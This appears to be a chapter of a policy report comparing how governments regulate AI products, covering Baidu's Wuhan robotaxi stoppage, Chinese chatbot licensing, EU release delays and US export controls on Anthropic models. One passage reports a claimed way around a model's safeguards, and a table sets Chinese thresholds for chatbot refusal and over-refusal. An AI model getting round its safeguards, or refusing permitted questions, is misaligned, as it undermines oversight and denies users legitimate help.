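On 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours.

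Passengers had very different experiences with the emergency system. One told reporters that an agent answered the SOS button within seconds and let him get out. Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and this passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Nobody has published an official count of the cars, and the police statement gave no number. The usual figure of about a hundred seems to come largely from a traffic officer who said in a news video that at least 100 were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the total at 80 to 100, while 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, wrote of dozens. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) gave the highest figure, "hundreds",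 but took it from social media posts. About a hundred is the best estimate, though the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

There were very probably several minor collisions, but the authorities haven't said how many. The reports conflict less than they seem to. Police said nobody was injured, which doesn't rule out damaged cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes online videos of cars hit from behind, and TechNode reports multiple rear-end collisions. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) is more cautious, and mentions one clip that appeared to show a highway crash.

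Police said they suspected a system failure. According to 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and carried out their "minimal risk" manoeuvre, which was to stop where they were. This explanation fits what people saw, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it.

It is often sensible for one confused car to stop on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping at once block roads and leave passengers sitting in fast traffic. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and its cars stopped in the road. A small pilot zone may not reveal this kind of failure because it has too few cars for a shared fault to disrupt the city.

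### A freeze that nobody announced

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their safety arrangements, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. According to the same report, the government had stopped issuing new permits nationwide, so companies couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities.

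Bloomberg's report of the suspension relied on unnamed people. Reuters couldn't immediately verify it or get an answer from the three ministries, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) later reported that permits had resumed, but it also relied on Bloomberg and unnamed people, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, the two accounts are detailed and consistent, and new permits did appear in July.

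The freeze penalized companies whose cars had not failed, because it added about three months to the waiting time (d in the earlier launch formula) for every company that wanted to expand. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023, by contrast, did not affect Waymo's permits. But the freeze did little to reduce the danger from cars already in service. Pony.ai and another competitor, WeRide, kept operating, and Bloomberg mentioned a suspension of Baidu's service only in Wuhan.

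Regulators have also frozen approvals for reasons other than safety. Bloomberg reports that they stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Even a company that tests its cars thoroughly can be delayed for months by a political problem it can't control.

Shenzhen continued to prepare for city-wide driverless taxis during the freeze, loosening its rules on 25 May, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). The national review ended in late June, and one of the first new permits let Momenta run tests in Shenzhen. Tessier writes in *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) that the resumed permits initially covered only tests and that each city still had to complete its own safety review. By late October, the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou,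 according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts, mostly away from the busy centre. One of the three was the development zone where the service had begun in 2022. FintecDaily reports that customers there completed trips, while some in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car.

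On 2 April Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation, but by early September the public still had no confirmed cause and no account of what Baidu had fixed. The central government had not published its industry-wide review either. Other companies may have learned the details privately, but outside researchers can't tell whether Wuhan reopened because the fault was fixed or because four months seemed long enough.

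### What the new standard asks of the cars

The industry ministry began work on a mandatory safety standard in 2025 and published a draft in February 2026, so the Wuhan stoppage can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced the later text. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft sent for approval in June required a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

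The government issued the final standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry's summary doesn't mention the rule on remote assistance. But a drafter says in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026) that a level 4 car in trouble must move to a safe area where it doesn't block traffic. The cars that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road in Wuhan would seem to fail that requirement.

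The standard also requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Outside laboratories will check this through simulations, track tests and road tests, and examine the manufacturer's safety file. From mid-2027, China's rules for selling these cars will therefore be much like Europe's prior approval. Baidu began offering paid driverless rides in Wuhan about five years before that date.

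Cities have added their own rules. Shanghai's took effect on 30 October 2026 and require companies to send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Companies normally need one remote safety officer per car, but officials can allow one for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Remote officers can't help much if the connection fails, so the duty to send people to the cars may matter more in another incident like the one in Wuhan.

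Liability is also becoming clearer. A draft traffic law that legislators first considered in August 2026 would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated system is driving. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. Baidu, meanwhile, was shifting risk to passengers. FintecDaily found that Baidu's updated user terms described the technology as still under test and treated passengers as having accepted risks such as network failure.

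Robin Li, Baidu's founder, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). China has no public counterpart to the US federal crash reports that let outsiders check part of Waymo's record. Its industry ministry is still developing standards for a system to manage safety incident data.

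### The police as first customer

Chinese officials decide who may sell robotaxi rides to the public, but they often bought facial recognition systems themselves. A police department that wants to identify people on camera can deploy a new system on the streets by signing a contract, and the people it films have no say in the decision.

In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied how these contracts affected the companies. They linked Chinese facial recognition firms to their public security contracts and to official registrations of their new software. Some police departments had many more surveillance cameras than others, so some contracts gave firms access to far more video. The economists compared how firms' software output changed after data-rich and data-poor contracts.

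Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts led firms to develop substantially more commercial software. The same data and algorithms could serve shops and offices as well as the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each produce ten commercial programs before their first contract. Afterwards, the firm whose contract involves few cameras produces 13, and the firm whose contract involves many produces 16. Both gained money and a prestigious customer, so the three extra programs are a rough measure of what the data added.

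*AI-tocracy* (2023) examines why local governments bought facial recognition systems. It combines nearly three million government contracts with news records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest in an area. To test whether the technology then reduced protest, the study used the weather, since people are more likely to gather on a fine day. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before.

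News records miss protests that censors hid, and the number of registered programs is a poor measure of their quality. The police may also have chosen firms that were about to grow anyway, although comparing data-rich with data-poor contracts reduces that problem. Neither study measured how often the systems identified the wrong person, so their findings on where facial recognition spread don't establish how safe it was.

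The finding on unrest is the most useful for predicting first deployment. It suggests that facial recognition reached some Chinese cities early because officials there faced protests, much as Bt maize reached the parts of Spain that had corn borers. We couldn't have identified those cities from a general label for China's regulatory culture.

China then exported the technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists examined about 1,600 international deals from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI. China's detailed rules on facial recognition took effect only in June 2025, long after its police had become major buyers of the technology.

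### Why Baidu's chatbot waited longer than its robotaxi

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. By then the company's driverless cars had been carrying paying passengers in Wuhan for a year. The chatbot, not the cars, needed clearance from Beijing, even though a car is more likely to kill someone.

China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This filing is in practice a licence, because the regulator's provincial office and then its national office review the application, and the provider can't lawfully launch until they accept it. An app built on a model that has already cleared the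 process usually needs only a simpler local registration.

A technical document from February 2024 set the following minimum tests, which providers run themselves or give to an outside organisation.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
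| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The document lists 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and the socialist system. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in demanding uses such as medical information.

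China has many chatbots despite these tests. The regulator had accepted 302 generative services by the end of 2024. Chinese users got domestic chatbots later than Americans got ChatGPT, but they had many to choose from within a year of ChatGPT's release.

The same state was quick with robotaxis and facial recognition but strict with chatbots, probably because it faces different risks from each. It can confine a robotaxi to one district and order it off the road. Facial recognition gives officials more control over the public. A chatbot can give millions of people across the country a forbidden answer on the same day, and its developer can't predict every answer. On this reading, officials can care more about how a failure would affect public order and their own authority than about how many people it might injure.

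### Slow rules and sudden crackdowns

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a cycle in Chinese regulation. China's leaders want growth, so agencies leave a new industry alone, and lower-level officials have little reason to report trouble. Problems build up until they alarm the leadership. Agencies then compete to show loyalty by cracking down, often too hard. Investors panic, growth suffers, and the leaders signal agencies to ease off.

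Zhang's main evidence comes from internet companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group days before it was due. In July 2021 they opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and removed its app from Chinese app stores. Didi paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan, and the app returned in January 2023. Zhang expects AI regulation to stay fairly lenient towards industry, apart from information control, because the state also invests in AI companies, buys from them and supplies them with data. She worries that officials will react too late to a serious danger.

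Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives more weight to the slow work that precedes a rule. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he compares this process to a funnel. The process starts with a real-world problem, such as face-swapping apps. Party ideology affects how officials see the problem, scholars and companies argue about solutions, and ministries finally bargain over the text. Officials also reuse their tools. They created the algorithm registry for recommendation systems and later used it for chatbots.

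Companies can influence this process. The first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. After criticism from Chinese academics and companies, the final version in July instead called for effective measures to improve accuracy.

Robotaxis fit parts of both accounts. The permit freeze looks like Zhang's cycle, since it halted new permits nationwide after years of encouragement and one embarrassing night. But it was mild by the standards of her account, because existing fleets kept running and permits resumed within months. The safety standard looks more like Sheehan's funnel, since a draft was already out before the cars stopped in Wuhan. For a company planning a launch, Sheehan's account is more useful for guessing what the eventual rule will contain, but Zhang's suggests that the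 company could lose permission before the rule arrives.

The next national rules may come faster. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement fits the pattern of robotaxis, where binding national rules come after years of local use. A general law could make permission more predictable, but only if it also limited unpublished orders like the permit freeze.

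### The Gulf states invite foreign firms

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also state-directed, but they have few robotaxi or medical AI developers of their own. Their governments invite and license foreign companies, often with a local partner. They don't have dozens of large cities writing competing rules, so a foreign company can deal with just a few officials.

WeRide's cars began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in late 2021 with a safety operator on board. The UAE gave the company a national licence for self-driving vehicles in July 2023, and in autumn 2025 it received permission to run commercial rides without an operator. An invitation got WeRide onto the road quickly, but getting permission to remove the operator took about four years. Momenta has since also started testing in Abu Dhabi, according to Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing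 Permit* (2026).

Dubai's experience shows the danger of choosing a single company. In 2021 its transport authority made Cruise the city's exclusive robotaxi provider until 2029, with plans for up to 4,000 cars. Cruise shut down without building that service. Dubai then signed agreements with several companies, including Baidu, which planned to have 1,000 cars there by 2028. A permissive state would have lost less when Cruise failed, because competitors wouldn't have needed a new agreement to enter.

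Saudi Arabia requires marketing authorisation for AI software that counts as a medical device, but it allows trials by selected firms. In April 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI began a trial with a Saudi hospital group in the eastern region of Al-Ahsa. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to an AI "doctor", which proposes a diagnosis and treatment for about 30 respiratory conditions. A human doctor has to approve the plan. Synyi intended to use the results to apply for Saudi approval.

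Synyi may have gone to Saudi Arabia as much for a willing hospital partner and a government eager to attract AI companies as to escape Chinese law. Since 2022, China has barred AI from replacing doctors in online consultations or generating prescriptions automatically. But a doctor signs off every treatment in the Saudi trial too, so Synyi might have been able to run something similar at home.

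## Are new AI models released later in Europe, and is regulation the reason?

A company in California can offer a new chatbot in Paris on the day it launches in New York, because a chatbot doesn't need local cars, roads or a partner hospital. If American companies release models later in Europe, regulation is an obvious possible reason, and several of those companies have publicly blamed it.

GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, counted how often large language models became available later in the EU and the United Kingdom than in the United States. It covered 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

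| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay for a model while it ranked as the most capable | 71 days, once | None |

Almost nine releases in ten therefore reached EU users on time. The percentages don't distinguish short delays from permanent absences, or minor models from major ones, so they are a rough guide to what Europeans missed. The 71-day delay applied to the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European programmers could use the model from the first day through Anthropic's API, which lets developers build it into their own products.

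Delays have also become rarer. GovAI suggests that the companies now have more experienced legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots.

All four companies are American, so part of the gap may just reflect the usual preference for launching at home. The study doesn't cover xAI, Microsoft or Apple, or the French company Mistral, which has its own reasons to launch first in Europe. It also leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose app Italy's privacy regulator ordered blocked in January 2025. It counts models rather than the features built on them, so the 11% excludes health services and phone assistants that aren't released in Europe.

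### How the researchers assigned causes

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. That is 18% of 375, so the total almost certainly counts a model twice if both EU and British users had to wait for it. The researchers named regulation as the main cause of 56 and attributed nine to other causes, which leaves three in neither group.

They worked from public sources and call their attributions tentative. Those 56 delays may also have had causes other than regulation. A company whose product isn't ready has an incentive to blame the law, and when a company gives no reason for a delay, outsiders have to guess. Burke (2025), in *Innovation Gap*, quotes the policy researcher Bill Echikson, who thinks companies hold products back mainly because they are unsure about penalties, but may also be "making a political point about overregulation". These problems probably inflate the figure of 56, though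 nobody can say by how much.

For some delays, there is evidence beyond the company's own account. In June 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission said publicly that Google had not given it enough information about its chatbot, Bard, and that the EU launch would have to wait. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later.

Data protection law seems to have caused most of the regulatory delays. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and the text and images developers collect from the internet contain a lot of it. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI and Google rely on the same basis, according to MLex's *Concerns over legal basis to process data for AI*, so a ruling against Meta could have hurt them too. GovAI found that models handling images, audio or live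 video faced greater barriers than text models, perhaps because faces and voices easily identify people.

The GDPR doesn't generally require permission before a launch. The company judges whether its product is lawful, and a regulator can later order it to stop. But a company that fears such an order may consult the regulator first and hold the product back until the regulator has no more questions. This can delay a launch by months, even though the official wait (d in the earlier launch formula) is zero.

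GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. The Act had little chance to cause delays, because its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months in the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. Repeating the study in 2028 would test the Act's effect much better.

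### Britain has nearly the same law but shorter waits

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but British and EU users have often waited different lengths of time for new AI models. This suggests that the text of the law didn't determine the delays.

| Product | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
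| Claude 3 Opus web app | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI's video generator, Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

GovAI attributes the difference to stricter enforcement in the EU and to slower decisions there about how the law applies to language models. Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts is an example. In June 2024 the Irish and British regulators both asked Meta to pause. The Irish regulator was acting for several European authorities, according to Computing's *Regulators block Meta from training AI on user data*, while the British regulator could decide alone. Meta resumed in Britain after about three months, once it had made it easier for users to object. The British regulator didn't formally approve the plan but let it go ahead and said it would keep monitoring it. In the EU, the authorities first had to agree on a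 common opinion about AI training, and Meta didn't start until May 2025, more than 11 months after the request.

An act that Parliament passed in 2025 gives the British regulator a duty to promote innovation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The act came after most of these delays, so it can't explain them. The regulator's attitude seems to predate the act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's approach to AI as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's.

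This is some of the better evidence that regulatory habits matter in their own right, because the rule for the sector was nearly the same in Britain and the EU. But other factors could explain part of the gap. Products for Britain don't need translating, and the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, don't apply there. Meta's rates also differ so much between the two markets that Meta alone may account for a good part of the gap. On the other hand, the EU has far more customers than Britain, which should make companies more willing to put up with trouble there.

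### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Enforcement also varied within the EU. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, hadn't told people about it, and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and refunded subscribers there.

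No other EU government blocked ChatGPT, although the same regulation applied in all of them. In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change. OpenAI published a clearer privacy notice, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after a four-week absence. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

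The block came suddenly and affected one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and network data also showed Italians turning to tools that hide a user's location, which suggests that many soon got around the block.

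Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found mixed effects. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Beginners may have been spending time on poor suggestions from the chatbot. An early version of a tool can evidently slow some users down, so losing it for a month doesn't always hurt their work.

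Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the block than shares in less exposed companies. That is a large gap for the loss of one chatbot for four weeks. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, or other news may have affected the same companies.

None of these studies measured what Italians gained from the block. The objection form and the clearer notice also helped people outside Italy, and both remained after it ended. Output on GitHub is easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure of the value of keeping one's data out of a training set.

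### The price of protection

Companies have blamed different laws for delays to AI features. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI the AI Act and Meta the GDPR, according to Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm. A Meta executive complained that European regulation can slow down even user safety tools. OpenAI's explanation doesn't contradict GovAI's finding on the AI Act, since a company can hold back a feature because it expects a law to cause trouble later.

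Jackson (2025) reports in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* that Google's AI summaries of search results reached eight EU countries nine months after the United States, and that Meta's chatbots took 18 months. Apple brought its AI features to EU iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

Meta also released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025. It couldn't physically stop Europeans from downloading them, so it used the licence to deny rights to the models to people and companies based in the EU. They could still use products that others had built with the models.

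Some consumer and privacy advocates don't deny the delays but attribute them to companies taking longer to comply with regulation. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that people aren't missing out if a company can't guarantee that its product respects the law, because such a product isn't yet safe to release in Europe. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer with the privacy group noyb, says most people don't expect companies to train AI on their posts.

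Their argument is strongest where the product changed during the wait. OpenAI made changes to get back into Italy, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the Irish regulator took it to court. The argument is weaker where a company spent months finding out what the law meant and then launched much the same product, because a faster answer from the regulator would have given Europeans the same protection sooner. In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, asks policymakers to take delays into account when they write and apply rules, but he doesn't claim that the delays outweigh the protection.

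Echikson's suspicion about political gestures is harder to judge. Staying out of a market of 448 million people as a gesture would be expensive for a company that sells subscriptions. Meta gives its Llama models away, so it loses little direct revenue by withholding one from the EU. That could help explain why Meta's rate is so high, although Meta also has more personal data to argue about than Anthropic does.

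### The best cyber models go to a chosen few

In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public releases in the EU or Britain. But they began to keep some of their most capable models from the public everywhere. GovAI lists three that went only to selected organisations: Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and its biology model, GPT Rosalind. Under this kind of trusted access, whether Europeans can use a model depends more on whom the developer selects than on European law.

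Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in early April. Amazon's cloud customers could use it only if they were on an approved list, and only from a data centre region in Virginia, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Britain was among the first foreign countries due to get access. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive on the planned release to British banks.

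On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after weeks of work with its partners and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

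Anthropic didn't publish a list of countries. Business Today (2026) repeats 14 names from the Financial Times:

- France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, all in the EU
- Switzerland and Canada
- Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India

The organisations reportedly included Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to iTnews that Australian organisations were on the list but wouldn't name them (*Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*). The number of organisations in each country isn't public, so we can't tell whether Europe got a fair share.

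The 14 countries are all American allies or close partners. Seven are EU members that apply the GDPR, including Italy, which had blocked ChatGPT, so strict data protection law evidently didn't disqualify a country. A security tool that searches software for flaws raises fewer questions about personal data than a chatbot trained on Facebook posts. Anthropic also had good reason to want flaws fixed in the software its customers use.

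### One letter from Washington

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and on Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States. Because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

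The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have found a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It accepted that the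 government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Without the evidence the government saw, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US government imposes controls, and Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Anthropic says it can restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations |
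| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

The shutdown didn't affect every version. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Selected American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026).

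ENISA's wait is harder to attribute to one government. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, while Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier. Both accounts can be true if talks began in April and Anthropic agreed in June. Export controls were in force for only 18 days of the wait, and ENISA waited another 72 days after they ended.

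The US government may still have had a say during those 72 days. Anthropic planned to coordinate with it before restoring access for foreign partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the company's own security checks or slow negotiators in Brussels could also have caused the delay, and nobody has published enough information to establish the cause.

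### Releases since May, and who decides now

GovAI's count stops in May 2026, so later releases must be checked individually. Fable 5 became unavailable and later returned at the same time for Americans and Europeans. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and postponed the full public launch (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It also agreed to let the administration screen the model's users (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). In both cases, the US government delayed access for most Americans as well as for foreigners.

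Europe still lagged in access to the most restricted models. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it hadn't opened to the agency. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, again only to vetted organisations, although security teams and life scientists can now apply for access.

Most people outside those organisations don't miss much in everyday use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public model, Fable 5.2, is the same system with safeguards that block or limit risky tasks. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The two differ where the safeguards apply, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. A Spanish electricity company without Mythos can therefore use an assistant that is almost as capable, but may get less help finding security flaws in its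 own network.

For the most capable cyber models, the developer's home government now seems to affect access more than the user's regulator does. European regulators contributed to a few dozen delays over eight years, usually for one product in one market. The US government cut off worldwide access to two models in one evening, though it did so only once and for less than three weeks. Anthropic had also chosen to restrict Mythos before any order required it to, so its own caution was the first obstacle for most organisations.

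The American government can still reimpose the controls, and that threat can influence a launch even without another order. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose them if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. In October, the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

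European regulators still matter for ordinary consumer products, especially those that use personal data. No export rule kept ChatGPT Health out of Europe.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to withdraw AI models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes similar calls elsewhere. Models that anyone can download partly avoid this problem, because no government can switch off a copy already running on a European company's computers. But CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that these models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers, and that the Chinese ones have weaker safeguards. A European bank that wants a model Washington can't withdraw may therefore have to do more of the safety work itself.

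## What happens when companies shop for a lenient jurisdiction?

Washington could cut off Anthropic's models because Anthropic is an American company. Other companies try to keep themselves, or their riskiest work, out of reach of a government they find too strict. They do this by jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing to test, launch or incorporate where the rules are lighter.

Shopping for a lenient jurisdiction can mean three things, which people often confuse. A company can move a test, as Uber did when it took its cars to Arizona. It can move itself, by registering or setting up in another country. It can also stay where it is and sell abroad what it may not sell at home. A badly run test usually endangers only a few participants and bystanders, while a product sold abroad can expose millions of people to harm. Moving the company may not put anyone new at risk, but it can leave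 injured people with nobody to sue.

### A birth in Mexico

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause Leigh syndrome, a brain disease that killed two children of a Jordanian couple. The couple turned to John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York. Zhang's team took the chromosomes out of the mother's eggs, put them into donor eggs with healthy mitochondria, and fertilised those eggs. The couple's son, born on 6 April 2016, was the first baby born from this technique.

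Zhang could not have legally run a trial in the United States, because since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials with embryos that carry heritable genetic changes. But his clinic had a branch in Guadalajara, and he told a reporter that in Mexico "there are no rules". *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) argues that he was wrong. Mexican federal regulations allow research on assisted fertilisation only to solve sterility that has no other solution, and this mother could conceive. The possible penalties were light, though: a fine of up to about $62,000, closure of the clinic, and detention for up to 36 hours.

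The team later disclosed that it had done the egg work in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in an update. That makes it less clear how far the Mexican research rule applied, but it gave American officials grounds to act. In an August letter, the FDA (2017) told Zhang that the embryo legally counted as a drug and a biological product, and that its export qualified for no exemption. In a letter dated 16 days after the birth, Zhang had asked the agency to discuss a trial. He had also promised not to use the technique in the United States again for foreign procedures until the FDA authorised a trial, yet he and his companies kept advertising it. The FDA asked him to explain how he would correct the violation, but its letter imposed no penalty.

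The child bore most of the risk and couldn't consent to it, while his parents gained a son and Zhang could advertise a world first. The team's report, *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* (2017), found that 2.36% to 9.23% of the mitochondrial DNA in the boy's tissues was mutated. It describes him as healthy at seven months and calls long-term follow-up crucial. Nature reported the same year that his parents had declined further testing unless he needed it medically, which is their right but leaves other families with little evidence about long-term outcomes.

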